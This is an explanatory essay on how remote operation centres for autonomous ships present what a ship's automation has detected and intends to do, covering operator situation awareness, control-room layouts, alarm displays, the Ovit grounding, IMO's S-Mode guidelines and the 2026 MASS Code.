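# Interface design for maritime remote operation centres and the display of what an autonomous ship intends to do

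## What a remote operator has to learn from a screen

A remote operation centre (ROC) is a place away from a ship from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. It is usually a room ashore, and older texts call it a shore control centre. It serves maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines as ships that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This definition covers both a crewed cargo ship with one remotely operated function and a crewless ship that crosses an ocean under software control. Few crewless or remotely operated ships are in service, though the number of successful trials is growing, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), which announced a voluntary safety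 code for them.

An officer on a ship's bridge can look out of the window, feel the hull roll and hear the engine change pitch. An operator in a ROC learns about the ship almost entirely through screens, loudspeakers and controls.

### Supervising a ship and steering one

Under the code, whose text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), remote operators need at least the qualifications set by the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote operation. Each ship has one master at a time, who may work from the ROC unless there are people on board, in which case the master should be on board with them. A remote operator's daily work, as described in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023), is to plan a voyage and upload the plan, watch the ship's progress, change its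 course or speed where necessary, and take radio calls from other ships that the automation does not answer.

How much the operator steers depends on the mode. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, separate remote control, in which the operator commands the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the ship steers itself and the operator watches and decides whether to step in. A supervisor has essentially one command, to take over, and can give it needlessly, at the wrong moment or not at all, while someone steering remotely can get any rudder or engine order wrong. A hazard analysis that Zhang and colleagues cite found about 51% more hazardous scenarios in the decision-making part of remote control than in that of supervision, and they take this as a sign that remote control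 is mentally harder. That inference seems weak, because the number of ways a decision could fail does not show how often it fails, and a supervisor may have to make the decision to take over having been looking at another ship a minute earlier.

MUNIN, a European research project of the 2010s on which Porathe worked, planned for one operator to monitor up to six ships on the open ocean, giving each about ten minutes of attention an hour. People are bad at monitoring automation that works well, and an operator who is "out of the loop" needs time to understand the situation again. Porathe estimates that a watch officer who has followed a situation on the bridge might act within seconds, whereas an operator who has been busy with another vessel more likely needs minutes. These are a designer's estimates and are not based on an experiment, but it is hard to dispute that the remote operator would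 take longer.

Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), draws a design rule from this. The automation should always have a plan and should already be carrying it out when it calls the operator, who can then overrule it. It should never hand control to an unprepared operator. If designers follow the rule, the operator's main task is to judge a manoeuvre rather than work one out, so the screen has to show the plan early enough for the operator to judge it.

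### The instruments and the rules

Most of what the operator knows about the surroundings comes from four sources that navigators already use. Radar measures the distance and bearing of whatever reflects its pulses. Software tracks each echo from sweep to sweep to estimate the object's course and speed, but the echo alone does not show what the object is.

The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, type, position, course and speed. It gives a remote operator these details about another vessel, provided that vessel carries one. IMO requires AIS (or, from 2028, a newer equivalent) on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on other voyages, and all passenger ships. A small fishing boat may therefore not transmit AIS data.

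The electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) shows the ship's position on a digital chart. Combined with satellite positioning and an autopilot, it already lets many ships avoid grounding without manual steering. Porathe calls this the anti-grounding half of navigation and considers it mature. Crews on the bridges he described in 2023 still did the anti-collision half manually. A collision avoidance system handles this half with software that detects a risk of collision, chooses an avoiding manoeuvre, and proposes or executes it.

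Cameras are an imperfect substitute for the view from the bridge. Zhang and colleagues describe a Norwegian simulator trial in which an operator handled the same encounter first with radar data alone and then with radar and a camera that had a narrow field of view. With the camera, the operator manoeuvred more cautiously, slowing down before turning sharply, and said afterwards that a full bridge view would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. One operator's choice proves little about operators in general, but it suggests that displaying the same situation differently can change how an operator manoeuvres the ship. Cameras also don't let the operator feel the motion of the hull, which is part of what seafarers call "ship sense".

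The operator uses this information to apply the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, especially Rules 15, 17 and 19. Under Rule 15, when two power-driven ships are crossing with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead of the other. Under Rule 17, the other ship initially keeps its course and speed. Rule 19 applies instead when ships cannot see one another in fog or other restricted visibility, so the operator needs to know the visibility at the ship to tell which rules apply.

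Porathe points out that the regulations ask for action that is "early and substantial", taken "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship". None of these rules gives a safe distance in miles, so a programmer has to turn such phrases into numbers. A close pass that the software calculates as efficient may look provocative to the officer on the other ship's bridge.

### One crossing encounter

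Navigators judge a crossing largely by two numbers. The CPA is the distance between two ships at their closest point of approach, and the TCPA is the time until they reach it. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its velocity relative to one's own. If both ships hold course and speed, their separation after time *t* is |**r** + **v***t*|. The square of that distance is a parabola in *t*, and its lowest point gives

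$$\mathrm{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CPA} = |\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,\mathrm{TCPA}|$$

A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If **v** is zero, they are moving in parallel and the distance between them never changes.

Suppose own ship, the one under supervision, steers north at 12 knots. Another power-driven ship is 4.5 nautical miles to the east and 4.0 to the north, steering west at 12 knots. The visibility is good. With coordinates given as (east, north), the other ship's relative position is **r** = (4.5, 4.0) and its relative velocity is **v** = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). Then **r**·**v** = −102 and |**v**|² = 288, so the TCPA is 102/288 = 0.354 hours, or about 21 minutes. The other ship will then be about 0.25 miles east and 0.25 miles south of own ship, which makes the CPA about 0.35 miles, or 650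 metres.

The other ship first appears about six miles off, 48° to starboard of the bow. Ten minutes later, the bearing has changed by only three degrees while the distance has nearly halved, a sign of collision risk. Own ship must give way. The table compares three courses, assuming for simplicity that own ship turns at once and keeps its speed.

| Own ship's manoeuvre | CPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes) | Result |
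|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0.35 | 21 | Crosses close ahead of the other ship |
| Turn 40° to starboard | 1.7 | 16 | Passes astern |
| Turn 20° to port | 1.4 | 26 | Passes ahead |

The two turns look nearly equal if judged only by distance. They differ under Rule 15 because the turn to port takes own ship across the bow of the vessel it is supposed to keep clear of.

Each minute of delay before the starboard turn reduces the passing distance by about a tenth of a mile, so the same turn made six minutes later results in a pass at 1.1 miles instead of 1.7. An absent operator could plausibly take six minutes to regain awareness of the situation. An operator who gives each of six ships ten minutes an hour could miss this encounter entirely while watching the others, unless the system raises an alarm.

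### Awareness, transparency and trust

Human factors researchers call what the operator needs situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which is now standard and is repeated in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is around, such as a ship to the north-east heading west at 12 knots. Level 2 is understanding what it means, in this case that the ships are crossing and own ship gives way. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next.

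On a self-steering ship, problems begin at the third level. The projection of 0.35 miles in 21 minutes holds only if own ship keeps going north. If the software is about to turn to starboard, the projection is wrong, and an operator who does not know about the turn may take over needlessly. Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, distinguishes awareness of the task from awareness of the automated agent and of the teamwork with it. A remote operator has to follow the traffic, the software responding to it, and who is in charge of what.

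Transparency means showing what the system perceives, concludes, plans and does. An explanation shows why it chose one manoeuvre over another. Endsley's talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* distinguishes the two largely by time. Transparency concerns the present and the near future and supports situation awareness, while explanations mostly concern the past and help people build a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. The National Academies committee made the same distinction. In its opinion, people under time pressure decide mainly from the live display, and explanations help later, by improving the mental model.

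Transparency and explanation overlap more than this suggests. One definition the committee quotes includes the system's reasoning in transparency, and the committee accepts that an explanation can be given before anyone asks for it. A crossing at sea also develops more slowly than events in a cockpit. The message "Turning 40° to starboard now, passing 1.7 miles astern" provides transparency, but with sixteen minutes before the ships meet, an attentive operator could also use an explanation such as "A turn to port would cross ahead of a ship that has right of way". The committee's view is the safer basis for design when an operator has just arrived at the alarm.

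Trust, an attitude towards the system, should also be distinguished from reliance, which is whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides what the system proposes. An overloaded operator may accept a turn proposed by software they distrust, and one who trusts the software may check every turn because company procedures require it. Inferring reliance from a trust questionnaire would therefore give the wrong answer for both operators.

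The evidence supports treating operators' understanding and their trust separately. A review by Zhang and colleagues found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust. The National Academies cite research in which explanations encouraged over-reliance, and other work in which they raised trust even when they contained no meaningful new information. The National Academies also report a more encouraging 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues on people working with a software agent. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection of it by 12%. Adding its uncertainty then raised correct use by only 2% but correct rejection by a further 14%. These figures measure reliance, and they suggest that showing uncertainty mainly helps people reject bad advice. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the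 system is in the current situation.

In the crossing encounter, then, the operator has to be able to answer five questions from the display:

1. What has the ship detected? One vessel, six miles off on the starboard bow, heading west at 12 knots, and whether radar, AIS or both supplied that information.
2. What does the system conclude from it? A crossing with a CPA of 0.35 miles, in which own ship gives way.
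3. What will the ship do, and when? Turn 40° to starboard at once and pass astern. If the system is waiting for an answer, the operator also needs to know how long it will wait.
4. Why that manoeuvre? It satisfies Rule 15, and the turn to port does not avoid crossing ahead.
5. How far should the operator believe all this?

The fifth question applies to each of the other four. The National Academies list separate uncertainties in the data, the system's interpretation of them, its projection and the outcome of the chosen action. In this encounter, if the other ship is making 13.5 knots instead of 12, holding course leads to a CPA of zero. If the speed is wrong by 1.5 knots in either direction, the turn to starboard still leaves at least 1.5 miles, but the turn to port could leave as little as 0.9.

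## How control rooms and workstations ashore are laid out

An operator supervising six ships has to find out which one needs attention before checking what it has detected or plans to do. A control centre therefore needs both a fleet overview and a detailed view of each ship. It also needs a way to bring in colleagues, since one person can hardly handle an emergency on one ship while watching the other five.

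### The MUNIN control centre

MUNIN, the European project that proposed six ships per operator, drew up one of the earliest detailed layouts between 2012 and 2015, for dry bulk carriers on long ocean voyages. Rødseth (2014), in *Control centre for unmanned ships*, assumed one centre for every 100 ships. A group of 30 ships would have nine people on duty: five operators, a relief operator, a supervisor, an engineer and a captain. The group would have only one "situation room" for difficult manoeuvres, which two ships might need at the same time. Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, describes the centre as three control rooms, each with six operators and a supervisor.

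*Final Report* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes the operator's desk with its six screens. One screen summarised all six ships. The other five showed a single ship's dashboard, electronic chart, radar, weather chart and conning display, which collects the heading, speed, rudder and engine readings a navigator steers by.

The project worked with six nautical officers to identify 145 items of information and sort them into nine dashboard panels, among them "Sailing", "Observations" and "Security". Each panel has a coloured flag. Green means everything is within preset limits, yellow means the operator should check something that is not critical, and red means the operator must act immediately. A ring beside the panels shows whether the ship is controlling itself, controlled from the shore, controlled manually by people on board, or in a fail-to-safe state, the fallback when normal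 operation is no longer possible.

Six ships with 145 items each come to 870 values, which the flags reduce to 54 colours. One person can scan that many if the designers have set the limits well. As MacKinnon and colleagues describe the rule, a flag changes when a value leaves its limits and the ship's software cannot correct it. If the rule were applied strictly, a ship could make a large avoiding turn while its flags all stayed green. In one of the project's test scenarios, the dashboard departed from the rule and notified the operator of a manoeuvre that the software was handling alone. This seems better, because an operator who first notices the turn on the radar may take it for a fault.

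After a red flag, the operator could silence the alarm and deal with the problem at the desk, or call the supervisor. The supervisor could reassign work and bring in the engineer or the captain, whom the project assumed to be legally responsible for the ships. The operator then had to brief these colleagues, who had not been following the ship. For precise steering, the captain and the operator went to the situation room, where chart-based software simulated the ship's upcoming movement and drew its predicted path. In MUNIN's trials, this equipment did not support precise steering as well as the project had hoped. MacKinnon and colleagues attributed this mainly to the software's limited functions and to operators who did not know how the ship handled. Even with better software, someone else would have to watch the operator's other five ships while the operator was in the situation room.

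### Centres in operation

Massterly, a Norwegian ship management company, runs a centre in Horten for three cargo ships. *Yara Birkeland* sails between Brevik and the Yara company's factory at Herøya, and *Marit* and *Therese* cross the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten for the food wholesaler ASKO, according to Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies the technology.

All three still carry crew. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that *Marit* had two people aboard in mid-2026 while awaiting final approval to sail without them. Only the chief engineer's job has moved ashore. Kongsberg Maritime's *Insights* (2024) announced that DNV, a company that certifies ships, had approved in principle a desk from which one engineer could monitor and control systems on three vessels. Massterly then increased the number of ships per operator in steps. A summary of its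 talk at the Advanced Maritime Technology Expo (2026) gives July 2025 for the approval of one ship, October 2025 for two, and February 2026 for the start of a trial with three. Massterly next wants approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes the first shift with three ships, when a technician in Horten worked with bridge teams at sea. The centre's screens repeated the ships' alarms and camera pictures, and showed general arrangement drawings (plans of where everything is on a ship) and some newer graphics. The technician said it felt "almost like standing on the bridge".

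The evidence from Horten so far is mostly about an engineer's desk. Kongsberg says that staff there can also take over a ship and steer it remotely if necessary. But an engineer who monitors the machinery of three ships with navigators aboard does not have to judge a crossing encounter on one ship while the other two sail on unwatched. The accounts of the centre come from the companies, their research partners and the trade press, so they are better evidence of what it contains than of how well it works.

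Survey companies already operate uncrewed vessels, and their control rooms have a different mix of staff. OMS Group, which surveys routes for undersea cables, opened a centre in Singapore in September 2026. According to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026), vessel pilots, survey specialists and project teams share one working environment there. The pilots are certified master mariners, and they supervise the vessels while incoming survey data are checked at the centre.

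Ocean Infinity, another operator of uncrewed vessels, has moved even more kinds of work ashore. MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* lists controlling the vessels' equipment, watching for marine mammals and processing data, and adds that a client's representative can follow a survey from an office elsewhere. Many of the people who depend on these screens therefore never steer a vessel. A surveyor, for instance, would want to know that the vessel is about to turn to avoid traffic, because the turn interrupts the survey line.

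### Shared screens and the fleet overview

A large shared screen is meant for people away from the operator's desk, such as a supervisor deciding who should take which ship, or a captain arriving during an emergency. Without one, the captain would have to read over the operator's shoulder or wait for a spoken summary just when the operator is busiest. Kongsberg's *Remote Operation Centre* (2022) offers a shared screen as a module, separate from the "near displays" at the workstation.

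One operator should not be able to fill the shared screen with a single ship, because the others would lose their common picture. The Nautical Institute's *Ergonomic criteria for control room equipment and layout*, a checklist for control rooms on ships, calls for a clear view between workstations, surfaces that do not reflect, and equipment placed where it will not distract other people. These points apply ashore with little change, but the checklist's requirement for a view over the bow does not.

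The fleet overview is meant to show the operator which ship to look at next, a narrower purpose than the wall screen's. A presentation on Massterly's plans, published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, distinguishes a "low attention view" for monitoring several ships from a "high attention view" for controlling one ship or supporting it through a sensitive operation. MUNIN's flags were a version of the low attention view. At Horten, this view was still under development in 2026, when Workboat365 reported that Massterly and Kongsberg Maritime were working on ship dashboards, "traffic light" displays and the right level of abstraction for them. Without such an overview, the operator has to check each ship in turn. Under MUNIN's routine of ten minutes per ship, a ship that developed a problem just after its check would not be checked again for 50 minutes unless an alarm sounded.

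Switching between the two views can also cause problems. In SEAMLESS, a research project that demonstrated fleet supervision in the Oslofjord in May 2026, the crew ashore normally see only the most critical information about each ship. When one ship has a problem, the system alerts them and rearranges the screens to show that ship in full, in the same way as for *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that maps and inspects the seabed. This spares the operator from searching for the right window. If several ships have problems at once, another crew takes over some of them, Krogness reports. But if the rearranged screens leave no room for the rest of the fleet, the operator can't see a second problem developing, and the other crew will take over without having watched it. A small fleet status strip in a fixed position would reduce that risk.

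### Controls and communication at the desk

Lislevand and Valli (2023), at the Oslo School of Architecture and Design, designed a detailed concept for an operator's console after visiting the centre for *Yara Birkeland*. The console has three screens, with the most important information closest to the operator. The desk is adjustable in height and curved to bring more of its surface within reach. Several desks can be joined so that operators can help each other and hand over command of a ship.

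For steering, the concept has a joystick with several modes. In standby, it starts the systems needed for control, such as positioning, rudders and thrusters. A second mode lets the operator turn the ship and move it along one axis. Others allow movement both lengthwise and sideways, up to full manual control of every movement at once. A cross-shaped light on the stick can illuminate one axis at a time. The light matters because an operator ashore cannot feel whether the ship has responded. Without a clear sign of the mode, the operator could push the stick while the automation is still steering, or let go of it believing that the automation has taken over again.

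Porathe doubts that someone who has supervised ships for years could still steer one entirely by hand. He would have the operator set a heading and a speed, or drag points of the planned route on the chart, for example to lead the ship around fishing boats. A joystick would remain for emergencies. The operator would press a button on top to suspend the automation, twist the stick to change heading, and tilt it to move the ship forwards, backwards or sideways. This order of preference seems right, since a dragged route still works over a slow connection, while a joystick needs a prompt response. A desk with no direct control would leave the operator unable to steer the ship whenever the software has no acceptable route.

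A communication panel connects the operator with other ships, people on board, engineers and rescuers. The technician in Horten told Workboat365 that the dialogue with the crew made the work possible, and that without it "it would be quite lonely here". Once the crew have gone, the radio may be the only way to learn what the officer on another ship intends. Porathe also proposes letting the operator respond to such a call by clicking on the route that the other ship has just announced, so that the automation plans around it. If the radio and the planning software are separate, the software can keep planning for the other ship's old course after the operator has heard that it will turn.

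A control room can also play sound from the remote site. *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy* (Veitch, Kaland and Alsos, 2021) describes a visit to air traffic controllers in Bodø who direct aircraft at distant airports. The controllers switched on ambient sound to hear the aircraft's engines. A microphone on a ship could give its operator similar cues, such as a change in engine noise or another ship's horn.

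### The display that appears with an alarm

On the morning of 23 March 2019, the engine room of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* received 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the oil sloshed in half-empty sumps and all the diesel generators shut down automatically to prevent damage. The ship, with 1,373 people aboard, lost propulsion and drifted to within about a ship's length of the rocks before the engineers restarted the machinery.

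Porathe, relying on interim findings, draws two lessons from this for control centres. An alarm should show what the automation is about to do, because the crew presumably did not realise that the alarms could lead to a sudden shutdown. It should also give the operator a way to stop that action, because the crew apparently had no chance to postpone the shutdown, even though sheltered water was only half an hour away.

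His answer is the "quickly getting into the loop" display, which appears automatically with an alarm and always has the same layout, so that operators can learn where to look. In his example, a ship crossing from the port side should give way but has not turned. Rule 17 then allows own ship to act.

| Part of the display | What it shows | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured border | Yellow for information, orange for a warning, red for an alarm | Orange |
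| Classification icon | The kind of problem; for another ship, its type, its size and the angle at which a person on the bridge would see it | A ship on the port bow |
| Countdown | The time until the automation acts, as a number and a shrinking pie chart | 36 seconds |
| Weather symbol | Day or night, visibility, wind and current | North-westerly wind of 15 knots, south-going current of 2.5 knots |
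| Text | The problem, the rule or checklist that applies, and the planned action with its time | The other ship is not giving way; Rule 17; a round turn to starboard |
| Chart or camera view | The surroundings, with own ship's planned route and the other ship's expected one | The two ships on a chart |
| Choices | Carry out the plan now, choose an alternative, or take manual control | Turn at once, or pick another route |

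The weather symbol is an eye that changes with the visibility. One version means that visibility is restricted in the legal sense, so Rule 19 applies. For a breakdown, the icon and text change, and a diagram of the faulty system could replace the chart. One option could then be "Defer engine shutdown", with the oil pressure and cylinder temperatures still on the screen.

The 36-second countdown is the most debatable item. It would suit an operator who has been following the ship, but Porathe expects one who has been busy with another vessel to need minutes, and by then the turn would be under way. He argues that a late operator does not leave the ship without a plan, because the automation always acts when the time runs out. In that case, though, the display would mostly inform the operator of a decision the automation had already made. Porathe also proposes "operator readiness levels", scheduled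 periods in which an operator must be able to respond within a stated time. The automation could use the level to raise the alarm earlier for an operator with many ships.

The display also has to work when the connection to the ship fails. Porathe proposes running a copy of the ship's control software ashore, in parallel with the original, so that the operator can follow the likely course of events during short interruptions. The message "Communication outage" would warn the operator that the picture now comes from the copy. This warning is essential because the ship may detect something that the copy has no data about.

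Two weaknesses are harder to repair. The display appears only if the automation has detected a problem, so it cannot warn the operator about an object that the sensors missed. It also does not show the system's confidence in its classification of the problem, so an operator could learn the automation's conclusion within seconds and still have no way to tell whether to believe it. Porathe presented the display as a first sketch that still needed testing, so it was not yet known whether it saves time.

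### Copying the bridge or designing for supervision

Designers of all these screens have had to decide how much of a ship's bridge to copy. One reason to copy it is that remote operators need seafarers' qualifications, so they already know how to read a radar, an ECDIS and a conning display. Kongsberg includes all three among its modules. While ships still have crews on board, using the same alarms at sea and ashore also gives crew and operators a common reference when they talk.

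A desk ashore lacks the sense of being aboard. Ole Andreas Alsos of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) says in the Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* that remote operation is also "about creating presence". His group designed its workstation to make operators feel connected to a distant vessel. That aim makes most sense when the operator has to steer, because steering requires continuous feedback on how the ship is moving.

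The argument for a new layout is that supervising ships from ashore differs from working on a bridge, which serves one ship and has windows its officers can look out of. Copying the chart, radar and conning display for six ships would produce 18 screens and still not show which ship to look at first. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues argue that the conventional bridge limited the earliest control centre prototypes, citing MUNIN as an example. This criticism is fair of MUNIN's chart, radar and conning screens but less fair of its flags, which have little to do with a traditional bridge. For their own laboratory at NTNU, they avoided titles such as "captain" and "master" and planned for an "autonomy operator", who would start with one vessel and take on several only once the risk was acceptable.

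Yang's (2026) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries*, goes further towards supervision. It concerns small ferries that the Cstrider project plans for the river in Gothenburg. The left main screen shows the whole fleet and which event has priority. The operator works on a selected event on the right main screen, which brings together the evidence, contact with the people involved, the automation's recommendation and the possible responses. Separate 24-inch screens show the individual ferries but are read-only, so the operator has to give every command on the right main screen.

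This arrangement avoids the problem of rearranged screens because the fleet and the individual ferries stay in view while the operator deals with one event. Keeping commands in one place should also make it harder to send an order to the wrong ferry, although the right-hand screen must clearly show which ferry is selected. The operator can only hold or stop a ferry, acknowledge or escalate an event, request assistance, or approve a recommended action. Yang built the screens with components from OpenBridge, a shared design library for maritime interfaces.

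There is little evidence that the design works. Two participants from Cstrider reviewed it, found its overall logic understandable and pointed out parts that needed refinement. People who know the project are likely to notice a missing function, but a review by two of them does not show how quickly an operator near the end of a shift would pick out the right ferry. Yang presents the prototype as a basis for simulator tests, not as a validated system.

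The best layout depends mostly on what the operator may have to do. The case for the supervisory layout is stronger when the operator watches several ships that steer themselves. If the same operator may also have to bring one of them alongside a quay manually, the centre needs a station with much of what a bridge provides, and enough staff to cover the other ships while someone is using it. Yang's design excludes remote steering, so if a ferry's automation failed in mid-river, someone on board or at another control station would have to bring it in.

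## Display standards: S-Mode and the code for autonomous ships

Yang and other designers of control centres could largely choose how to arrange their screens. Makers of bridge displays have less freedom, because IMO and the bodies that write technical standards regulate parts of what appears on a radar or an ECDIS. They do so partly because navigators often change ships, and the next ship's equipment may come from another maker, with different menus, symbols, function names and factory settings. *A Critical Analysis of IMO S-Mode Guidelines* links these differences to inconsistency in how navigators understand and use essential information.

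If a remote operator had six ships from different suppliers and the centre simply repeated their displays, the operator would have to adjust to a different display with every switch between ships. This could happen several times an hour.

### The grounding of *Ovit*

On 18 September 2013, the tanker *Ovit* ran aground on the Varne Bank, a shallow area in the Dover Strait, while carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Italy. Nobody was hurt, and the ship floated free after nearly three hours. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found in its *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) that the planned route ran straight over the bank. The ship carried no paper charts. An inexperienced third officer had drawn the route on the ECDIS, and neither the master nor the officer on watch had checked it.

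The ECDIS's route-checking page listed the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. When investigators showed the page to the ship's officers, the officers thought the route was free of hazards because the words "no alarms", which referred to the system's input data, appeared lower down.

Another safeguard was the safety contour, a depth line that separates safe water from water that may be too shallow. An ECDIS has to raise an alarm when the ship is about to cross it. The company's formula was the ship's draught (7.9 metres) plus 1 metre for squat (the extra depth to which a moving hull sinks), multiplied by 1.5, which gives 13.35 metres. With that setting, the ECDIS would have used the next deeper contour on the chart, at 20 metres, but the actual setting was the maker's default of 30 metres. The ship routinely crossed the 30-metre contour in safe water, so the officers had little reason to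 pay attention to it, and the chart showed much less clearly where they could safely go.

The contour alarm almost certainly did not work. Someone had set an option called "display and highlight dangers" to "never". This should have removed only the highlighting, but it apparently disabled the alarm as well. The ECDIS could not have sounded an alarm anyway, because its audio output did not work. The officer on watch had also chosen a chart scale that left out critical details. A pattern of bars on the screen warned of this, but he did not recognise what it meant. It took him 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground.

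An operator ashore also missed a chance to prevent the accident. A monitoring system at Dover Coastguard sounded an alarm 23 minutes before the grounding, as *Ovit* approached the bank. The operator on duty was unqualified, unsupervised and busy talking to another ship by radio. The operator chose "authorise" from a menu instead of "acknowledge", so the alarm did not sound again when the ship came closer. MAIB concentrated on the lack of training and supervision, but any busy operator could confuse two commands with such similar names and different effects.

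In his foreword, MAIB's chief inspector counted over 30 makers of ECDIS, each with its own interface, and saw little evidence of a common approach. Yet the *Ovit* accident is fairly weak evidence for making displays alike, and stronger evidence for testing a design with its users before making it standard. All the deck officers had taken a course on the ship's ECDIS model, although the master had felt too embarrassed to ask questions in front of junior colleagues. The third officer had then used it for five months. If every maker had copied the design, every ship would have had the same misleading label and the same option that disabled an alarm.

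### From a standard mode to guidelines

The proposal for S-Mode, short for "standard mode", reached IMO in about 2007. Under the proposal, every maker's equipment would offer one standard interface alongside the maker's own. A navigator new to a ship could switch to the standard interface, and makers could keep innovating in theirs. IMO later included the idea in its work on e-navigation, the introduction of new information technology in shipping.

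Equipment manufacturers resisted a fully standardised mode. In *S-MODE*, their international association, CIRM, argued that designing the full interface by committee would inevitably harm innovation and override users' preferences. CIRM's Richard Doherty (2018), in *S Mode and the Bridge Displays of the Future*, called such a mode "constraining and unnecessary". CIRM proposed standardising particular parts of every display instead, and the group drafting the guidelines adopted this as its technical baseline.

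The makers therefore wrote the starting point for rules on their own products, though with some checks on their influence. Australia, South Korea, the Nautical Institute and others also backed the first draft, IMO's *Guidelines on Standardized Modes of Operation, S-Mode* (2017). Doherty recounts in *S Mode update* that users took part in usability tests and that the results led to changes. He calls the outcome "always-on standardization". IMO's Maritime Safety Committee approved the guidelines in 2019 as circular MSC.1/Circ.1609. By then they had little in common with the original idea, and their title referred to user interface design instead of a mode.

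The guidelines cover four areas:

- **Settings.** Standard settings give a navigator a known starting point on an unfamiliar display, and user settings allow for personal preferences.
- **Terms and icons.** The same function has the same name, abbreviation and icon on different makers' equipment. This includes the shortcuts to common functions.
- **Grouping.** Related information appears together.
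- **Access.** The navigator can reach essential information and functions quickly.

Makers still decide the overall look of the screen, how most of the menus work and which functions to add, so a navigator still has to learn part of each new display. But navigators don't have to find and switch on the standard parts, as they would if the standard were a separate mode. With a separate mode, officers who normally used the maker's own mode would also have had little practice in the standard one, and might have used it for the first time in a difficult situation.

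Guidelines like these could have helped on *Ovit*, where the safety contour was one of several similar-looking settings on the same page. Better grouping might have made the safety contour harder to overlook. A standard default would have helped less, because the right depth depends on the ship's draught.

The main argument for more uniformity is that training does not reliably make up for the differences between makers' systems. CIRM acknowledges that training on particular models of ECDIS has been unpopular with many shipping companies and users, and *Ovit*'s officers could not use their ECDIS properly even after such training. The argument about innovation is strongest where nobody yet knows what works. Navigators have used radar for decades, but designers have only recently begun to display an autonomous ship's planned movements, and a committee that standardised a whole layout now could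 choose a bad one. This argument is weaker for symbols, because it probably matters little whether a planned turn is a dashed or dotted line, provided that it looks the same on every screen and nothing else looks like it.

### From guidelines to tests

The 2019 guidelines are part of a set of rules. IMO's performance standard for the presentation of information on navigation displays, resolution MSC.191(79), contains the general requirements. The Committee amended it by resolution MSC.466(101) at the same session where it approved the guidelines. Another circular, SN.1/Circ.243, covers navigation symbols, terms and abbreviations.

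The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, supports all of these with a test standard called IEC 62288. IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2021) is the edition that includes the 2019 changes. It specifies requirements for displays, methods of testing them and the results required. A laboratory can therefore fail a display that uses the wrong symbol, which would be difficult if the rule were only that symbols should be clear.

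Passing a test does not guarantee a safe interface. DNV had certified the model of ECDIS on *Ovit* after tests against another IEC standard, but MAIB found that a menu option could disable a mandatory alarm. IEC 62288 also covers only displays on board ships, so a screen in a control centre ashore is outside its scope even if it shows the same radar picture.

### What the MASS Code asks of an interface

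IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) does cover remote operation centres on shore. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The code is non-mandatory and applies to cargo ships, so it would not cover the ferries that Yang designed for. It is also goal-based, meaning it sets out what a system should achieve and leaves the technical means to the designer.

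Under the code, a ROC should have a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The ship's flag state, or an organisation it recognises, issues the certificate after a survey that includes inspecting and testing the centre. A surveyor will therefore have to decide whether the centre's screens satisfy the code. The table lists the main provisions on interfaces, with an assessment of whether a surveyor could check them at the desk.

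| Provision | Operative words | Could a surveyor check it on a screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (8.7) | Operators can "understand and interpret system outputs" and have "ample time and sufficient information" | Partly. The outputs are visible, but the code gives no figure for ample time |
| Human-centred design (9.2) | Designers consider "the characteristics and competence of expected users" | No. The evidence would be in design records and user tests |
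| Transparency (9.13) | "Transparency should be maintained in the system design" | No. The code does not define transparency |
| Explainability (10.4) | Software is "transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life" | Hardly. The details mostly concern documents and staff knowledge |
| Alerts (13) | Stations for several ships have "the means to organize alerts per MASS" | Yes, by triggering alerts from two ships |
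| Override (16.5) | The means are "simple to operate" and "allow for control to be taken immediately" | Mostly, by taking control during a test |
| Remote operations (18) | "The present control location is clearly indicated" | Yes, by transferring control and looking at the displays ashore and on board |

A surveyor can most easily check the provisions on alerts, takeover and the location of control. Provisions on what the operator understands are much harder to check, although the operator needs that understanding to judge a manoeuvre.

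For example, "ample time" is as vague here as it is in the COLREGs, and the surveyor would need a number. Section 8.7 also asks that operators "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions. No operator could meet this literally for six ships at once if catching up with an unwatched ship takes minutes.

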